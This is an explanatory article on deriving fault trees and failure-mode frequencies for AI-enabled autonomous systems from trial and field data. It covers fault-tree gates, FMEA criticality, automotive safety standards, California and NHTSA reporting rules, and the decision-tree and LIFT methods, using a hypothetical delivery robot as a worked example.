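# Learning fault trees and failure-mode frequencies from the operational data of AI-enabled autonomous systems

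## Fault trees, failure mode tables and why they are hard to draw for AI systems

A fault tree is a diagram that traces one system failure, shown at the top, down through AND and OR gates to the component failures and conditions that can cause it. A failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the parts instead. It is a table that lists how each part can fail, why, how often and with what effect. Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and car making have used both for decades. They usually produce them at design time from drawings, handbooks and their own judgement.

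An AI-enabled autonomous system, such as a self-driving car, drone or delivery robot, is a machine that acts without continuous human control and relies on machine-learned components, for example to recognise objects. Because design-time analysis has weaknesses for such machines, researchers have turned to the records of trials and field operation. Fault trees and FMEAs both have exact definitions, and these records can help build them. Algorithms can infer the gates of a fault tree from logged failures, and counts from the same logs can supply the frequencies for an FMEA.

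### Gates, structure function and cut sets

The root of a fault tree is the top event, the system failure whose causes the tree shows. The leaves are basic events, which are component failures or conditions that the analyst does not break down further. An OR gate passes a failure upward if at least one of its inputs has failed, while an AND gate does so only if all of them have.

A hypothetical delivery robot must stop for obstacles on the pavement. It has a camera and a lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light), each with software that detects obstacles. Another piece of software, the planner, decides when to brake. The top event is "does not stop for an obstacle". It happens if the planner reacts late, or if the camera and the lidar both miss the obstacle.

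```
Robot does not stop for an obstacle
└─ OR
   ├─ Planner reacts late (P)
   └─ AND
      ├─ Camera misses the obstacle (C)
      └─ Lidar misses the obstacle (L)
```

*Actual causality in fault trees* (Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2026) gives the standard formal version. A status vector assigns 1 to each basic event that has occurred and 0 to the rest. The structure function Φ takes a status vector and returns 1 if the top event occurs and 0 otherwise. To compute it, one works upward from the leaves, treating each gate as the logical operation of the same name. For the invented robot, Φ = P OR (C AND L).

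A cut set is any set of basic events that is enough to cause the top event, and it is minimal if removing any one event makes it insufficient. Three basic events allow eight status vectors, and five of them cause the robot's top event: P alone, C with L, P with C, P with L, and all three together. Only two of these five cut sets are minimal, {P} and {C, L}. The planner is thus a single point of failure, while the two sensors back each other up. Caltais and colleagues use a real tree of the same shape, for a canal lock in Utrecht that opens for migrating fish. The lock stays shut if the electricity fails, or if neither the online public nor the lock operator acts on the fish visible on an underwater camera.

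Trees built only from AND and OR gates are coherent, which means that further failures never repair the system, so a cut set remains a cut set when another event is added to it. This makes trees easier to analyse but limits what they can express. For example, if the robot's camera and lidar both miss a real obstacle, but the camera reports an imaginary one at the same moment, the robot stops by luck. AND and OR gates over those three errors cannot represent how the false detection cancels the effect of the two misses.

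### Putting probabilities on the tree

If each basic event has a probability, the tree yields a probability for the top event. For a gate whose inputs are independent and have probabilities p₁ to pₙ, Dang, Peterseim and colleagues (2025), in *Fuzzy Fault Trees*, give the usual rules:

- AND gate: p = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ
- OR gate: p = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

The failure probability of an OR gate is one minus the probability that none of its inputs fails. In their worked example, a road trip fails if both the phone and the car fail, and either of two faults disables the car. The phone fails with probability 0.8, and the car faults have probabilities 0.1 and 0.4. The car therefore fails with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.46, and the trip fails with probability 0.8 × 0.46 = 0.368.

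For the invented robot the same rules give

P(does not stop) = 1 − (1 − p_P) × (1 − p_C × p_L).

When all the probabilities are small, this is close to p_P + p_C × p_L, with one term for each minimal cut set. The product shows how redundancy reduces the probability of failure. If each sensor misses one obstacle in a hundred and their misses are independent, both miss the same obstacle only once in ten thousand, but often the misses are not independent.

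The rules can also fail because of the tree's structure alone, when two branches share an event. "A or (B and C)" has the same structure function as "(A or B) and (A or C)", but event A appears twice in the longer form. If each event has probability 0.1, gate-by-gate arithmetic gives the correct 0.109 on the short form. On the long form it gives 0.19 × 0.19, about 0.036, because the AND rule treats its two inputs as independent although both contain A. The usual remedy, according to Dang and colleagues, is to translate the tree into a binary decision diagram, a branching chart that tests each basic event at most once along any path. The worst-case running time grows exponentially, but the method is fast in practice.

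### What an FMEA row contains

The US armed forces formalised FMEA in 1949. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (Younus, Kabir and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a typical row from the handbook that car makers now use. The row covers the part of a car's electric window motor that switches current between pairs of coils. The failure mode is that this part intermittently connects the wrong coils. The effect is that the motor has too little speed and torque, which is given a severity of 6. The cause is that a small carrier bends where it touches the carbon brush. This bending is also a failure mode of the carrier, so rows at different levels form chains of cause and effect, much like the branches of a fault tree.

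The US Department of Defense standard *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (MIL-STD-1629A, 1980) adds columns for how an operator would detect the failure and for any design features that compensate for it. It divides severity into four categories, from catastrophic (death or loss of the weapon system) to minor (an unscheduled repair).

The main difference from a fault tree is that, under the standard, the analyst treats each failure as the only one in the system. The robot's camera row would therefore list the effect of a missed obstacle as slight, since the lidar still detects it. The standard makes an exception for failures that nobody can detect, for which the analyst must also consider the effect of a second failure. A camera gives no sign when it misses an obstacle, so a careful FMEA of the invented robot would arrive at the pair {C, L}, but with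 an extra step that the fault tree does not need.

How often a mode occurs is the weakest column in many FMEAs. Car makers have commonly rated occurrence from 1 to 10, largely by judgement. The Department of Defense standard has a coarser scale for cases without failure-rate data. It runs from level A, for a mode that makes up more than 20 per cent of the item's overall failure probability, to level E, for one that makes up less than 0.1 per cent. Where data exist, a calculated number replaces the rating:

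C_m = β × α × λ_p × t

| Term | Meaning | Where the analyst gets it |
|---|---|---|
| C_m | criticality of the failure mode: expected number of failures with the given effect | the calculation |
| β | probability of that effect once the mode has occurred | judgement, from 0 (no effect) to 1 (certain loss) |
| α | share of the component's failures that take this form | published sources, test and operational data, or judgement |
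| λ_p | failure rate of the component | for electronic parts, the military handbook MIL-HDBK-217 |
| t | operating time, in hours or cycles | the definition of the mission |

Suppose a hypothetical relay fails twice per million hours. If 40 per cent of its failures leave it stuck open, and half of those end the mission, then a ten-hour mission gives 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.000002 × 10, or four expected losses per million missions. Adding this figure for all failure modes of the same severity gives the criticality of the whole item. *Criticality Analysis*, a page on the reliability-engineering site ReliaWiki, explains that the formula assumes a small, constant failure rate. The Department of Defense advised engineers to use the results only to set relative priorities, because they depend so much on judgement.

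### Components that fail with nothing broken

An FMEA of the invented robot's three basic events fills up unevenly:

| Component | Failure mode | Type of failure | Possible cause | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | reacts late | delayed function | a crowded scene slows the computation | unknown |
| Camera | misses the obstacle | no function | low sun, dark object on dark ground | unknown |
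| Lidar | misses the obstacle | no function | black surface reflects little light | unknown |

Naming the failure modes is the easy part. The types in the third column come from the car makers' handbook, which lists seven: no function, partial, degraded, intermittent, unintended, exceeding and delayed function. Campean, Yildirim and colleagues (2024), in *Extending the function failure modes taxonomy for intelligent systems with embedded AI*, applied the list to a cruise control that reads speed-limit signs and found that it needed only modest changes. They dropped "degraded function" and "exceeding function" for outputs that are categories, such as "limit 50", because a category is either right or wrong. They kept "exceeding function" for the distance to the sign, which is continuous. They also added "early function", so that engineers would ask about outputs that arrive too soon. They analysed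 a proposed feature on paper, without failure data, and they remark that engineers know little about how AI components fail in driving.

The first difficulty is filling in the column for causes. In the car-window row, the cause was a bent part. In the camera row, the network can miss the obstacle even when the lens is clean, the circuits are sound and the program is free of bugs. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), the international standard ISO 21448, recognizes that systems that must sense their surroundings can behave dangerously "despite these systems being free from the faults" that older standards address. It gives machine learning as an example. The 1980 military procedure did not deal with this problem because it excluded software from its scope.

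A circumstance takes the place of the bent part. ISO (2022) calls it a triggering condition, a specific condition of a scenario that sets off the hazardous reaction. In its example, an emergency braking system on a motorway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The recognition software already had the weakness, and the triggering condition is whatever about the sign at that moment led to the mistake.

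Experts would therefore have to list the triggering conditions in advance to complete the cause column. They mostly work by brainstorming, which Younus and colleagues describe as prone to bias, speculative for technology without a failure history, and likely to miss unexpected interactions between components. Even a patient team would struggle with the number of combinations. Ten conditions, such as light, rain, clutter and obstacle colour, at three levels each make 59,049 combinations, and nobody knows beforehand which ten matter. ISO acknowledges this uncertainty by defining performance limits as known or unknown at any given time and by including a clause in the standard on evaluating unknown scenarios.

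The frequency column is even harder to fill in. MIL-HDBK-217 can give a failure rate for an electronic part because many near-identical parts have run for long periods, and correction factors for environment and quality adjust the rate for a new use. There is no comparable population for a neural network that detects obstacles. Its miss rate depends on what comes into view and can change with the next software update. The formula C_m = β × α × λ_p × t therefore has no known value for the failure rate λ_p, or for α, because one mode's share of all failures can't be calculated without knowing the other modes.

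In the old standard, the Department of Defense preferred data from tests on the specific equipment, under the same conditions of use, to data from any handbook. For learned components, such test data is nearly essential. ISO's specification *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) has a subclause on safety analysis from test results and another on collecting field data.

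### Faults and performance limits: one analysis or two?

If a camera can miss an obstacle even when it is working properly, an analyst has to decide whether the miss belongs in the same fault tree as a broken cable. The car industry is still debating this. The relevant standards apply only to series-production road vehicles, so they don't cover the hypothetical robot, but its designers would face the same choice.

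ISO 26262, the standard for functional safety, covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, including random hardware failures and systematic faults such as programming errors. ISO 21448 covers functional insufficiencies, which are gaps in the specification or limits of technical performance that become dangerous under a triggering condition. It includes the insufficiencies of AI algorithms but leaves electronic faults to ISO 26262. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts and extends both standards for AI. ISO describes it as covering output insufficiencies as well as systematic errors and random hardware errors in AI elements.

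ISO concedes that functional insufficiencies could count as systematic faults. It keeps them separate because ISO 26262 assumes that the function is safe as specified and that danger arises only from deviations. An engineer who follows that standard looks for departures from the specification and has no reason to ask whether a system that met it perfectly would hurt someone. The remedies also differ, since engineers address an insufficiency by changing the function or the sensor requirements, testing across many scenarios, and monitoring for incidents in the field.

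Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, argue for a single treatment. They describe the method behind BMW's first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h and allows the driver to look away. In their experience, the standards overlap, which duplicates work and can leave gaps in responsibility between them. Engineers also spend effort keeping two sets of documents consistent.

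They also object that ISO 26262 cannot avoid dealing with performance limits, because the same components are subject to both faults and performance limits. The standard's working principle is to resolve every identified error. Suppose a car must detect any pedestrian within 50 metres and locate them to within one metre. No current perception system does this every time, and intensive testing will always turn up violations, which engineers can make rarer but cannot eliminate.

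According to Werling and colleagues, the division used to work because a driver could step in. In a lane-keeping assistant, no driver can control a violent steering movement, so a simple limiter developed to the strictest level of ISO 26262 prevents it. A driver can correct a gentle drift out of the lane, and field tests can show that such drifts are rare enough, say once in a thousand hours. At Level 3 and above, the driver is no longer an immediate fallback, so detection has to be nearly free of both faults and misses. Werling and colleagues find that ISO 21448 is vague on how to turn an acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into a target for each component. They add that ISO/PAS 8800 presupposes that these targets have already been set.

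Werling and colleagues write as developers defending the method by which they brought a product to approval, and they grant that faults and performance limits call for different measures. ISO allows work on requirements to draw on both standards. The remaining dispute is whether different remedies justify separate analyses. Both standards are also being revised. On its *Road vehicles* project page, the German standards body DIN lists a revision of ISO 21448 as under way since October 2025, and the vocabulary for the next edition of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* was still a working draft in March 2026.

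The case for putting faults and performance limits in a single tree is stronger when calculating how often a system fails, because separate trees would miss failures that combine the two. If a broken cable disables the invented robot's lidar and glare then hides an obstacle from its camera, the robot keeps driving. A tree of faults would contain only the cable and a tree of performance limits only the glare, so neither would show the combination that caused the failure. ISO's vocabulary already follows the logic of fault-tree gates. A single-point functional insufficiency leads directly to hazardous behaviour, as {P} does for the robot, while a multiple-point one does so only together with insufficiencies in other elements, as in {C, L}.

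The distinction is still useful in the causes column of the FMEA. A broken cable has to be replaced, while glare may call for more training data or a different sensor. Their frequencies are also measured in different units, with cable failures counted per hour of operation and obstacles hidden by glare counted per encounter in low sun.

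## Turning trial and field logs into failure records

Most methods that learn fault trees need a failure record table, which has one row per observation and a yes or no for each basic event and for the top event. A delivery robot's raw log instead holds camera frames, lidar sweeps, detection scores, planner commands, wheel speeds and error codes. It has no column for an event such as "camera missed the obstacle", so engineers have to construct one, and their choices limit which trees an algorithm can later find.

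### Choosing the top event and the rows

The analyst has to define the top event first, because the same log can yield quite different failures. *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (Zheng, Clark and colleagues, 2025) contrasts two studies of self-driving cars. One counted disengagements, in which the car hands control back to the driver, and the other counted errors of the perception system. These definitions lead to different fault trees, because a perception error can occur without a disengagement, and a driver can take over when the perception system has made no error. The wording of the top event matters even for simpler machines. *Automated fault tree learning from continuous-valued sensor data* (Verkuil, Budde and Bucur, 2022) points out that "heater does not start" and "heater stops after short operation" can have completely different causes.

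For the invented robot, "does not stop for an obstacle" could mean that it hits the obstacle or only that it stops too close to it. Suppose its engineers define the failure as not coming to rest before reaching an obstacle in its path.

Analysts then decide what each row represents. A row can cover an hour of operation when recording a broken cable, but should cover a single encounter when recording a missed obstacle. Rows that cover too much make separate failures look simultaneous. If each row were a trip with forty obstacles, the camera might miss the first and the lidar the thirtieth. The row would then show that both sensors failed but the robot stopped for every obstacle, which contradicts the AND gate in the true tree.

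If both sensors miss an obstacle, the robot's software registers no encounter, and the table lacks the row that matters most. The engineers need a second source to show that the obstacle was there, such as a person who reviews the video, a bumper that registers contact, or a detection that the robot makes later from closer up.

### Turning signals into yes or no

Some basic events are logged as a yes or no, such as an error code from a failed lidar. Most start as numbers, and someone has to choose a cut-off. Sometimes the task determines the cut-off. For example, a robot approaching an obstacle must brake by a certain moment to stop short of it. The camera "misses" the obstacle if the detector doesn't report it early enough for the robot to brake by then, even if it reports it a moment later. The planner "reacts late" if it takes too long to process a scene for a brake command to come in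 time.

An algorithm can choose a limit from past failures when nobody knows the right one. Verkuil and colleagues did this with records from domestic heaters that the manufacturer Intergas had installed across the Netherlands. The data had 31 million rows from 2015 to 2020, each covering one heater on one day. Each row gave the day's minimum, maximum, average and range for 27 sensor readings, such as water temperatures, water pressure and gas use. It also recorded whether each of 11 failures that the heater diagnoses itself had occurred.

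To find the cut-offs, Verkuil and colleagues borrowed a step from C4.5, an algorithm for learning decision trees. It measures how mixed a set of rows is by its entropy:

E = −(p₀ log₂ p₀ + p₁ log₂ p₁)

Here p₀ is the share of normal days and p₁ the share of failure days. Entropy is 1 when the two are equally common and 0 when only one kind is present. A cut-off splits the rows into those at or below it and those above it, and its gain is the drop in entropy that results:

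gain = E(all rows) − w₁ × E(rows at or below) − w₂ × E(rows above)

The weights w₁ and w₂ are the shares of rows on each side. Suppose a hypothetical data set has 50 failure days and 50 normal days, which gives an entropy of 1. If a cut-off puts 40 failure days and 10 normal days on one side, and 10 failure days and 40 normal days on the other, each side has an entropy of about 0.72 and the gain is 0.28. A perfect cut-off would have a gain of 1. The algorithm tries every value in the data as a cut-off and keeps the one with the highest gain. It then labels the side with more failures "yes".

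One of the 11 failures is a warning that the heater issues when its supply-water sensor reads 0 °C. For this warning, the best cut-off on the day's lowest return-water temperature was 21 °C, with a gain of 0.60. Each cut-off applies to only one failure; for a missing flame signal, the best cut-off on the same daily minimum was 27.21 °C.

Once the cut-offs were set, a tree-learning program called LIFT built 44 trees, one for each pairing of a failure with a daily statistic. Verkuil and colleagues scored each tree by the correlation between its gates' inputs and outputs, where 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no relationship. The best trees for the two water-temperature warnings scored 0.96. For most other failures, the best score was between 0.21 and 0.35. The method found no significant tree for one failure, a sensor fault at the heater's self-check.

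The manufacturer's specialists confirmed that the trees contained meaningful relationships. For failures they already understood, they found the important variables in the trees. This supports the trees' treatment of known mechanisms, but it doesn't show whether the trees were right about failures that nobody yet understood.

The highest scores should also be interpreted with care. For the supply-water sensor, the algorithm found a cut-off of 0 °C, with a gain of 0.86, but this is the temperature at which the manufacturer set the heater to issue its supply-water warning. Recovering that rule is a good check on the method, but it adds no new knowledge about heaters.

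Bad sensor readings can also become events in a fault tree. Some temperature sensors occasionally reported 327.67 °C, the largest value their memory can hold. Verkuil and colleagues removed heaters with clearly corrupt data but kept these extreme values because they occur in real use. One tree then linked the supply-water warning to days on which the machine's highest temperature was above −34.03 °C, which would not indicate trouble in a working heater. The link appeared because the sensor was often stuck at its maximum, so the event represents a faulty sensor even though its label describes a temperature.

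Each sensor also gets only one cut-off per failure and daily statistic. If both low and high pressure were dangerous, a single cut-off could capture only one of them. Verkuil and colleagues accepted this limit to keep computing time to minutes per tree.

### Lining up events in time

Two events belong in the same row only if they could have acted together. The heater table groups events by day, so the lowest water pressure and the lowest water temperature in a row might have occurred twelve hours apart, yet an AND gate would treat them as simultaneous.

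The invented robot needs much finer timing. Its camera, lidar and planner run at different rates and may use different clocks, so the engineers first convert all timestamps to one clock. They then set a time window for each encounter, which might open when the obstacle comes within sensor range and close when the robot stops or reaches it. The window should be long enough to include the causes of a failure but short enough to exclude unrelated errors.

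Whether a failure record captures the cause of a crash can depend on how much time before the crash it covers. In October 2021, a Pony.ai test car in California hit a road divider and a traffic sign. California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) reports that a diagnostic function could mistake a tiny rounding difference for an error in the car's position. The driving system shut itself down, and the car crashed within 2.5 seconds. A table that recorded only the state at impact would show the automated system as off and miss the cause. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) avoids this problem by counting a crash if the system was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before it.

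### Exposure, context and the rows where nothing happened

A table of failures alone is not enough to calculate a frequency. Zheng and colleagues show this with the AI Incident Database, a public collection that then held 878 reports of harm or near-harm from AI. The database can help explain why systems fail, but not how often, because nobody knows how many systems are in use and some incidents go unreported. A failure record table therefore needs a measure of exposure, the amount of operation in which a failure could have occurred. If each row is an encounter, the number of rows gives the exposure for missed obstacles, but the engineers still have to log operating hours for the broken cable.

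Each row should also include the software version and the operating conditions, such as weather, light and type of route, so that an analyst can separate rows recorded under different versions or conditions. These columns need not become events in the tree.

Suppose the invented robot's engineers have done all this for 10,000 obstacle encounters. The camera misses 200 obstacles, the lidar misses 100, and 18 of these are the same obstacles. The planner is late five times, never in the same encounter as a sensor miss. Because many rows are identical, the table shrinks to five patterns:

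| Planner reacts late (P) | Camera misses (C) | Lidar misses (L) | Robot does not stop | Encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | no | 9,713 |
| no | yes | no | no | 182 |
| no | no | yes | no | 82 |
| no | yes | yes | yes | 18 |
| yes | no | no | yes | 5 |

The top event occurs 23 times. Three of the eight possible combinations never occur: a late planner with a camera miss, with a lidar miss, or with both. The design-time tree predicts a failure in all three, but these records cannot confirm those predictions.

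An algorithm needs both the 23 failures and the uneventful encounters to have grounds for choosing the AND gate. Keeping only the failures would save a great deal of storage and labelling, but in those rows the camera and the lidar always miss together, so "the camera misses" explains the 18 sensor failures as well as "both miss" does. Only the 182 encounters in which the camera missed the obstacle and the robot still stopped show that a camera miss is not enough to cause a failure.

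Verkuil and colleagues matched each failure day with the most recent normal day of the same heater, which kept the heater's age about the same. The low-pressure warning had 52,489 failure days, so its table had about twice that many rows. This matching makes half the rows failures, and Verkuil and colleagues warn that the probabilities on their trees hold only for the balanced data. For the invented robot, the same ratio would raise the failure rate in the table from 0.23 to 50 per cent. It would also discard most of the evidence for the AND gate, because a random sample of 23 of the 9,977 successful encounters would include, on average, fewer than one of the 182 camera-only misses.

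The weather column adds something that the five patterns hide:

| | Fog | No fog |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 500 | 9,500 |
| Camera misses | 120 (24%) | 80 (0.8%) |
| Lidar misses | 75 (15%) | 25 (0.3%) |
| Both miss | 18 | 0 |

Fog was present in only one in twenty encounters but in all 18 joint misses. If the engineers had left out this column, it would look as if the two sensors were prone to joint misses in all weather.

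### Trial logs and field logs

During a trial, developers choose the route, often put a safety driver on board, and can record the full sensor stream. They can later have people label the obstacles in the recording and rerun the detector on it to see what it missed. This makes it much easier to fill in the columns for basic events.

If a safety driver brakes before the robot or car would have had to, though, nobody knows whether it would have stopped by itself or whether the top event would have occurred. Developers can simulate what would have happened, but the answer then depends on the simulation. *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, the rules that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted in April 2026, requires developers to report a system failure whatever a simulation predicts about its outcome.

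The choice of route also affects the counts. In its disengagement report for December 2015 to November 2016, the self-driving company Waymo reported 635,868 autonomous miles on California's public roads, the vast majority on suburban streets in and around Mountain View. Failure frequencies from those miles would not apply to a dense city centre. If the invented robot's engineers had deliberately sent it out on foggy days, its 500 foggy encounters would overstate how often it meets fog in service.

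Laboratory tests and simulations go further in this direction. Zheng and colleagues describe tests in which researchers simulate accidents or inject errors into a perception system. Such tests can produce rare combinations on demand, including the three missing from the robot's table, so they can help determine the gates of a tree. However, their counts reflect the test plan. Zheng and colleagues add that physical tests are still necessary to validate or calibrate the virtual ones.

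Field logs come from ordinary service, so they reflect the mix of conditions that matters, and there can be far more of them than trial logs. According to California State Assembly figures, all companies together drove just over 9 million test miles in the state in the year to November 2025, 4.2 million of them driverless. Waymo alone drove 61.5 million miles between the start of 2023 and September 2025, including 32.3 million with passengers.

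Field logs lack labels. No safety driver notes when something looks wrong, and nobody can review millions of miles of video. Companies may also keep less of the sensor data. California requires a recorder that saves at least the last 30 seconds of sensor data before a collision, and companies testing vehicles must keep that data for three years. The requirement does not cover encounters that ended without a collision, such as the 182 in which the robot's lidar made up for the camera.

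Trial logs can establish which component errors lead to failure, and field logs can show how often the surrounding conditions occur. Combining them works only if both use the same definitions and come from the same software, or at least record where they differ.

### What California and US federal rules require

Researchers outside the companies depend on data that the law requires to be made public. For years their main source was California's annual disengagement reports. The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined a disengagement as a deactivation of autonomous mode after a detected failure of the technology, or when safety required the driver to take control. For driverless cars, it covered deactivations required for safety. For each disengagement, the reports gave the type of road, whether a driver was on board, who or what initiated it, and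 a plain-language description of the facts behind it. They also listed the miles each vehicle drove in autonomous mode each month.

These reports contained a possible top event, some conditions and a measure of exposure. They had no yes-or-no columns for components, and anyone who wanted causes had to extract them from the written descriptions.

California ended the requirement in April 2026. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) explains that the reports gave no meaningful insight into safety because they included precautionary and routine interventions. The old definition was narrower than this suggests, since it covered only detected failures and interventions required for safety. But cautious and bold drivers could judge quite differently whether safety required an intervention, which would make their companies' counts differ.

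Five kinds of report now apply. Under California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026), monthly reporting began on 26 August 2026 and the first quarterly reports were due on 30 September, so the new series is only a few months old. In the table, "deployed" vehicles are in public use outside a test programme. Level 3 cars need a driver ready to take over, while Level 4 and 5 vehicles do not.

| Report | Who files it | What triggers it | Main contents |
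|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | all permit holders | a crash that meets the federal criteria | the full federal crash report |
| System failure | tests with a driver, monthly; deployed Level 3 cars, quarterly | a driver takes over because of a malfunction | date, time, coordinates, causes |
| Immobilization | driverless tests, monthly; deployed Level 4 and 5 vehicles, quarterly | a driverless vehicle is stuck in a traffic lane and needs a person to retrieve or drive it | place, duration, how it was moved, whether it blocked emergency services |
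| Hard braking | all tests, monthly | a sharp loss of speed on a road with a limit of at least 35 mph | object perceived, its distance and closing speed, strength of braking |
| Miles travelled | tests, monthly; deployed vehicles, quarterly | driving in autonomous mode | total miles, for each vehicle during tests |

A developer that had no failures, immobilizations or hard braking during a test period must report that too, so an analyst can tell a month without these events from one with a missing file.

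The system-failure report is the closest successor to the disengagement report. In it, developers sort failures by cause, using categories such as software, hardware, other road users, weather and loss of communication. The California DMV defines a system failure as a malfunction, including degraded performance, that keeps the automated system from driving reliably. This definition may leave out some of the most useful cases. For example, a camera that misses a dark object on dark ground may be working exactly as built, so whether a developer reports the takeover that follows could depend on how it interprets "malfunction".

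Before immobilization reports, the department learned of such events only from social media and the news. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put traffic signals out, and Waymo vehicles stopped in the road. The new report would record whether several of one company's vehicles were stuck within 50 metres of each other, which hints at a common cause, but the cause is not a required field.

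The hard-braking report is the closest to a row in a failure record table. It uses a fixed threshold, counting an event if the vehicle loses at least 3 metres per second while slowing at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second. California DMV's *Braking Event Reporting Template* (2025) has columns for the vehicle, time and place, the perceived object, its distance and closing speed, and the braking itself. The object can be entered as "no recognized object", which could indicate a false detection. Missed obstacles are harder to find this way because a vehicle that does not detect an obstacle does not brake for it.

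The template has no column for weather or software version. An analyst could look up the weather, since the coordinates are precise to about eleven metres from north to south. The department can request the software version when it investigates an incident, but developers do not have to include it in the routine monthly reports on braking or system failures. For privately owned vehicles in non-commercial use, manufacturers may omit the date, place and vehicle number from reports of system failures and immobilizations, and without the date and place an analyst cannot look up the weather.

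U.S. federal rules require companies to report a crash to NHTSA within five days if it kills someone, sends anyone to hospital, involves a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, or sets off an airbag. The rules cover automated driving systems and driver-assistance systems that steer and control speed under a driver's supervision. For automated driving systems, companies must also report a crash within five days if a vehicle has to be towed, and they include many lesser crashes with property damage in a monthly report.

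The current order was issued in April 2025, took effect that June, and runs for three years from the date of issue. In *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, NHTSA has also sought a three-year reinstatement of its approval to collect the reports. The advocacy group Consumer Reports welcomed the decision to keep crash reporting but objected that the amended order drops some earlier requirements and does little about underreporting.

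The federal form includes the software version and whether the vehicle was within its intended operating conditions. Companies may ask NHTSA to keep both confidential, along with parts of the written account. The order does not require them to report miles driven, so analysts have to get exposure data elsewhere.

Outsiders can use California's mileage reports to estimate how many times per mile test vehicles brake hard or suffer a reported system failure. They cannot learn a fault tree like the robot's from these records, because no report covers the encounters in which one sensor missed an obstacle and another caught it. Only the developers' own logs could include those encounters.

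## Learning the tree with statistical tests

An algorithm can search a table of failure records for the gates that best explain the top event. The earliest attempts grew a decision tree from the records and then translated it into a fault tree. *Automatic inference of fault tree models via multi-objective evolutionary algorithms* (Jimenez-Roa, Heskes and colleagues, 2022) traces learning fault trees from data back to one such algorithm, IFT, which builds on ID3, a standard decision-tree learner.

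Madden and Nolan (1994), in *Generation Of Fault Trees From Simulated Incipient Fault Case Data*, developed IFT to diagnose faults that come on gradually, such as a valve that begins to leak. These are harder to recognise than outright failures because the signals drift rather than stop. They simulated a system's response over time and used the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal down into frequencies, to extract features for the learner. Their follow-up, *Monitoring and diagnosis of multiple incipient faults* (1999), diagnosed a simulated pneumatic robot arm from its response to a test signal, including cases with several faults at once. Because they simulated the faults, they knew which ones were present and avoided the labelling problem of field logs.

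### Reading rules off a decision tree

A decision tree is a flowchart of questions about one row of the table, and its leaves are predictions. ID3 puts the question with the highest information gain at the top. Information gain is the drop in entropy, the same measure used to set the cut-offs for the heaters. ID3 then repeats the choice within each branch until all the rows there have the same outcome or no useful question remains.

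The invented robot's table has an entropy of only 0.0235, because just 23 of its 10,000 encounters end in failure. Splitting the rows by whether the lidar missed the obstacle removes 0.0105 of this. Splitting by camera misses removes 0.0086, and splitting by late planner reactions 0.0045. The lidar question therefore comes first, and one more question in each branch separates the failures completely:

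```
Lidar misses the obstacle?
├─ yes: Camera misses the obstacle?
│       ├─ yes: does not stop (18 encounters)
│       └─ no:  stops (82)
└─ no:  Planner reacts late?
        ├─ yes: does not stop (5)
        └─ no:  stops (9,895)
```

This looks a little like a fault tree but works differently. Jimenez-Roa, Heskes and Stoelinga (2021), in *Fault Trees, Decision Trees, And Binary Decision Diagrams*, compare the two point by point. Their main differences for this purpose are:

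| | Fault tree | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Inner nodes | gates that combine the events below them | questions about one variable |
| Leaves | basic events | outcomes, such as "stops" |
| Direction of analysis | from the leaves up | from the root down |
| Branches below a node | any number | usually two |
| Can two nodes share a branch? | yes | no |
| Usual origin | experts | data |

To convert one into the other, an analyst follows each path that ends in failure and collects the events answered "yes". The robot's tree has two such paths, which give {L, C} and {P}. Joining these sets with an OR gate produces exactly the design-time fault tree.

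The two trees still give different predictions if the planner reacts late and the lidar alone misses the obstacle. The decision tree predicts that the robot stops, because it has no planner question on the lidar's "yes" side. The fault tree predicts a failure, because the translation drops the "no" answers. No such encounter is on record, so we can't tell from the data which prediction is right. Dropping the "no" answers is safe only in a coherent system, where a further failure never makes a failed system work again.

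If the log had contained late planner reactions among the lidar misses, the planner question would have appeared on both sides of the decision tree. One path would have produced {L, P}, which is a cut set but not a minimal one, because P alone is enough to cause the failure. Jimenez-Roa, Heskes and Stoelinga therefore recommend simplifying the translated tree. They also warn that a small change near the root of a decision tree can produce a completely different structure. The robot's lidar question ranked first by a narrow margin, and another 10,000 encounters could easily put the camera question first.

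For their own demonstration, they generated 1,000 random rows from a published fault tree for a container seal with seven basic events. The decision tree they learned from these rows contained all the cut sets. However, they gave every basic event a probability of one half, so the rows covered practically all 128 combinations of events. Failures in a working machine are far rarer, so most combinations never appear in its data.

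Even a perfect translation gives a flat tree, an OR over several ANDs. It lists the combinations of events that make the system fail but omits the subsystems through which the failure propagates.

### How LIFT builds gates

In *LIFT*, Nauta, Bucur and Stoelinga (2018) set out to learn those chains of events as well. Their algorithm builds a fault tree directly, gate by gate, and uses a statistical test to narrow down which links between events could be causal. They took the idea from causal decision trees, which are designed to find causes rather than just good predictors.

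LIFT takes a table of failure records without times. The table must also have a column for every intermediate event that is to appear in the tree (Linard, Bucur and Stoelinga, 2019, *Fault Trees from Data*). An intermediate event is the output of a gate below the top, such as the failure of a subsystem. LIFT may leave some of these columns unused, but it can't add an intermediate event that has no column.

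For the invented robot, the intermediate event is "no detection reaches the planner" (N). The engineers could fill in the column for N from the list of obstacles that the detection software passes on. It would read "yes" for the 18 encounters in which both sensors missed the obstacle.

Verkuil and colleagues, who adapted LIFT for the heater data, describe the procedure as a loop:

1. Start with a tree that contains only the top event.
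2. Pick an event in the tree that has no gate below it yet.
3. Form every possible gate for it, both AND and OR, over every group of columns up to a maximum size.
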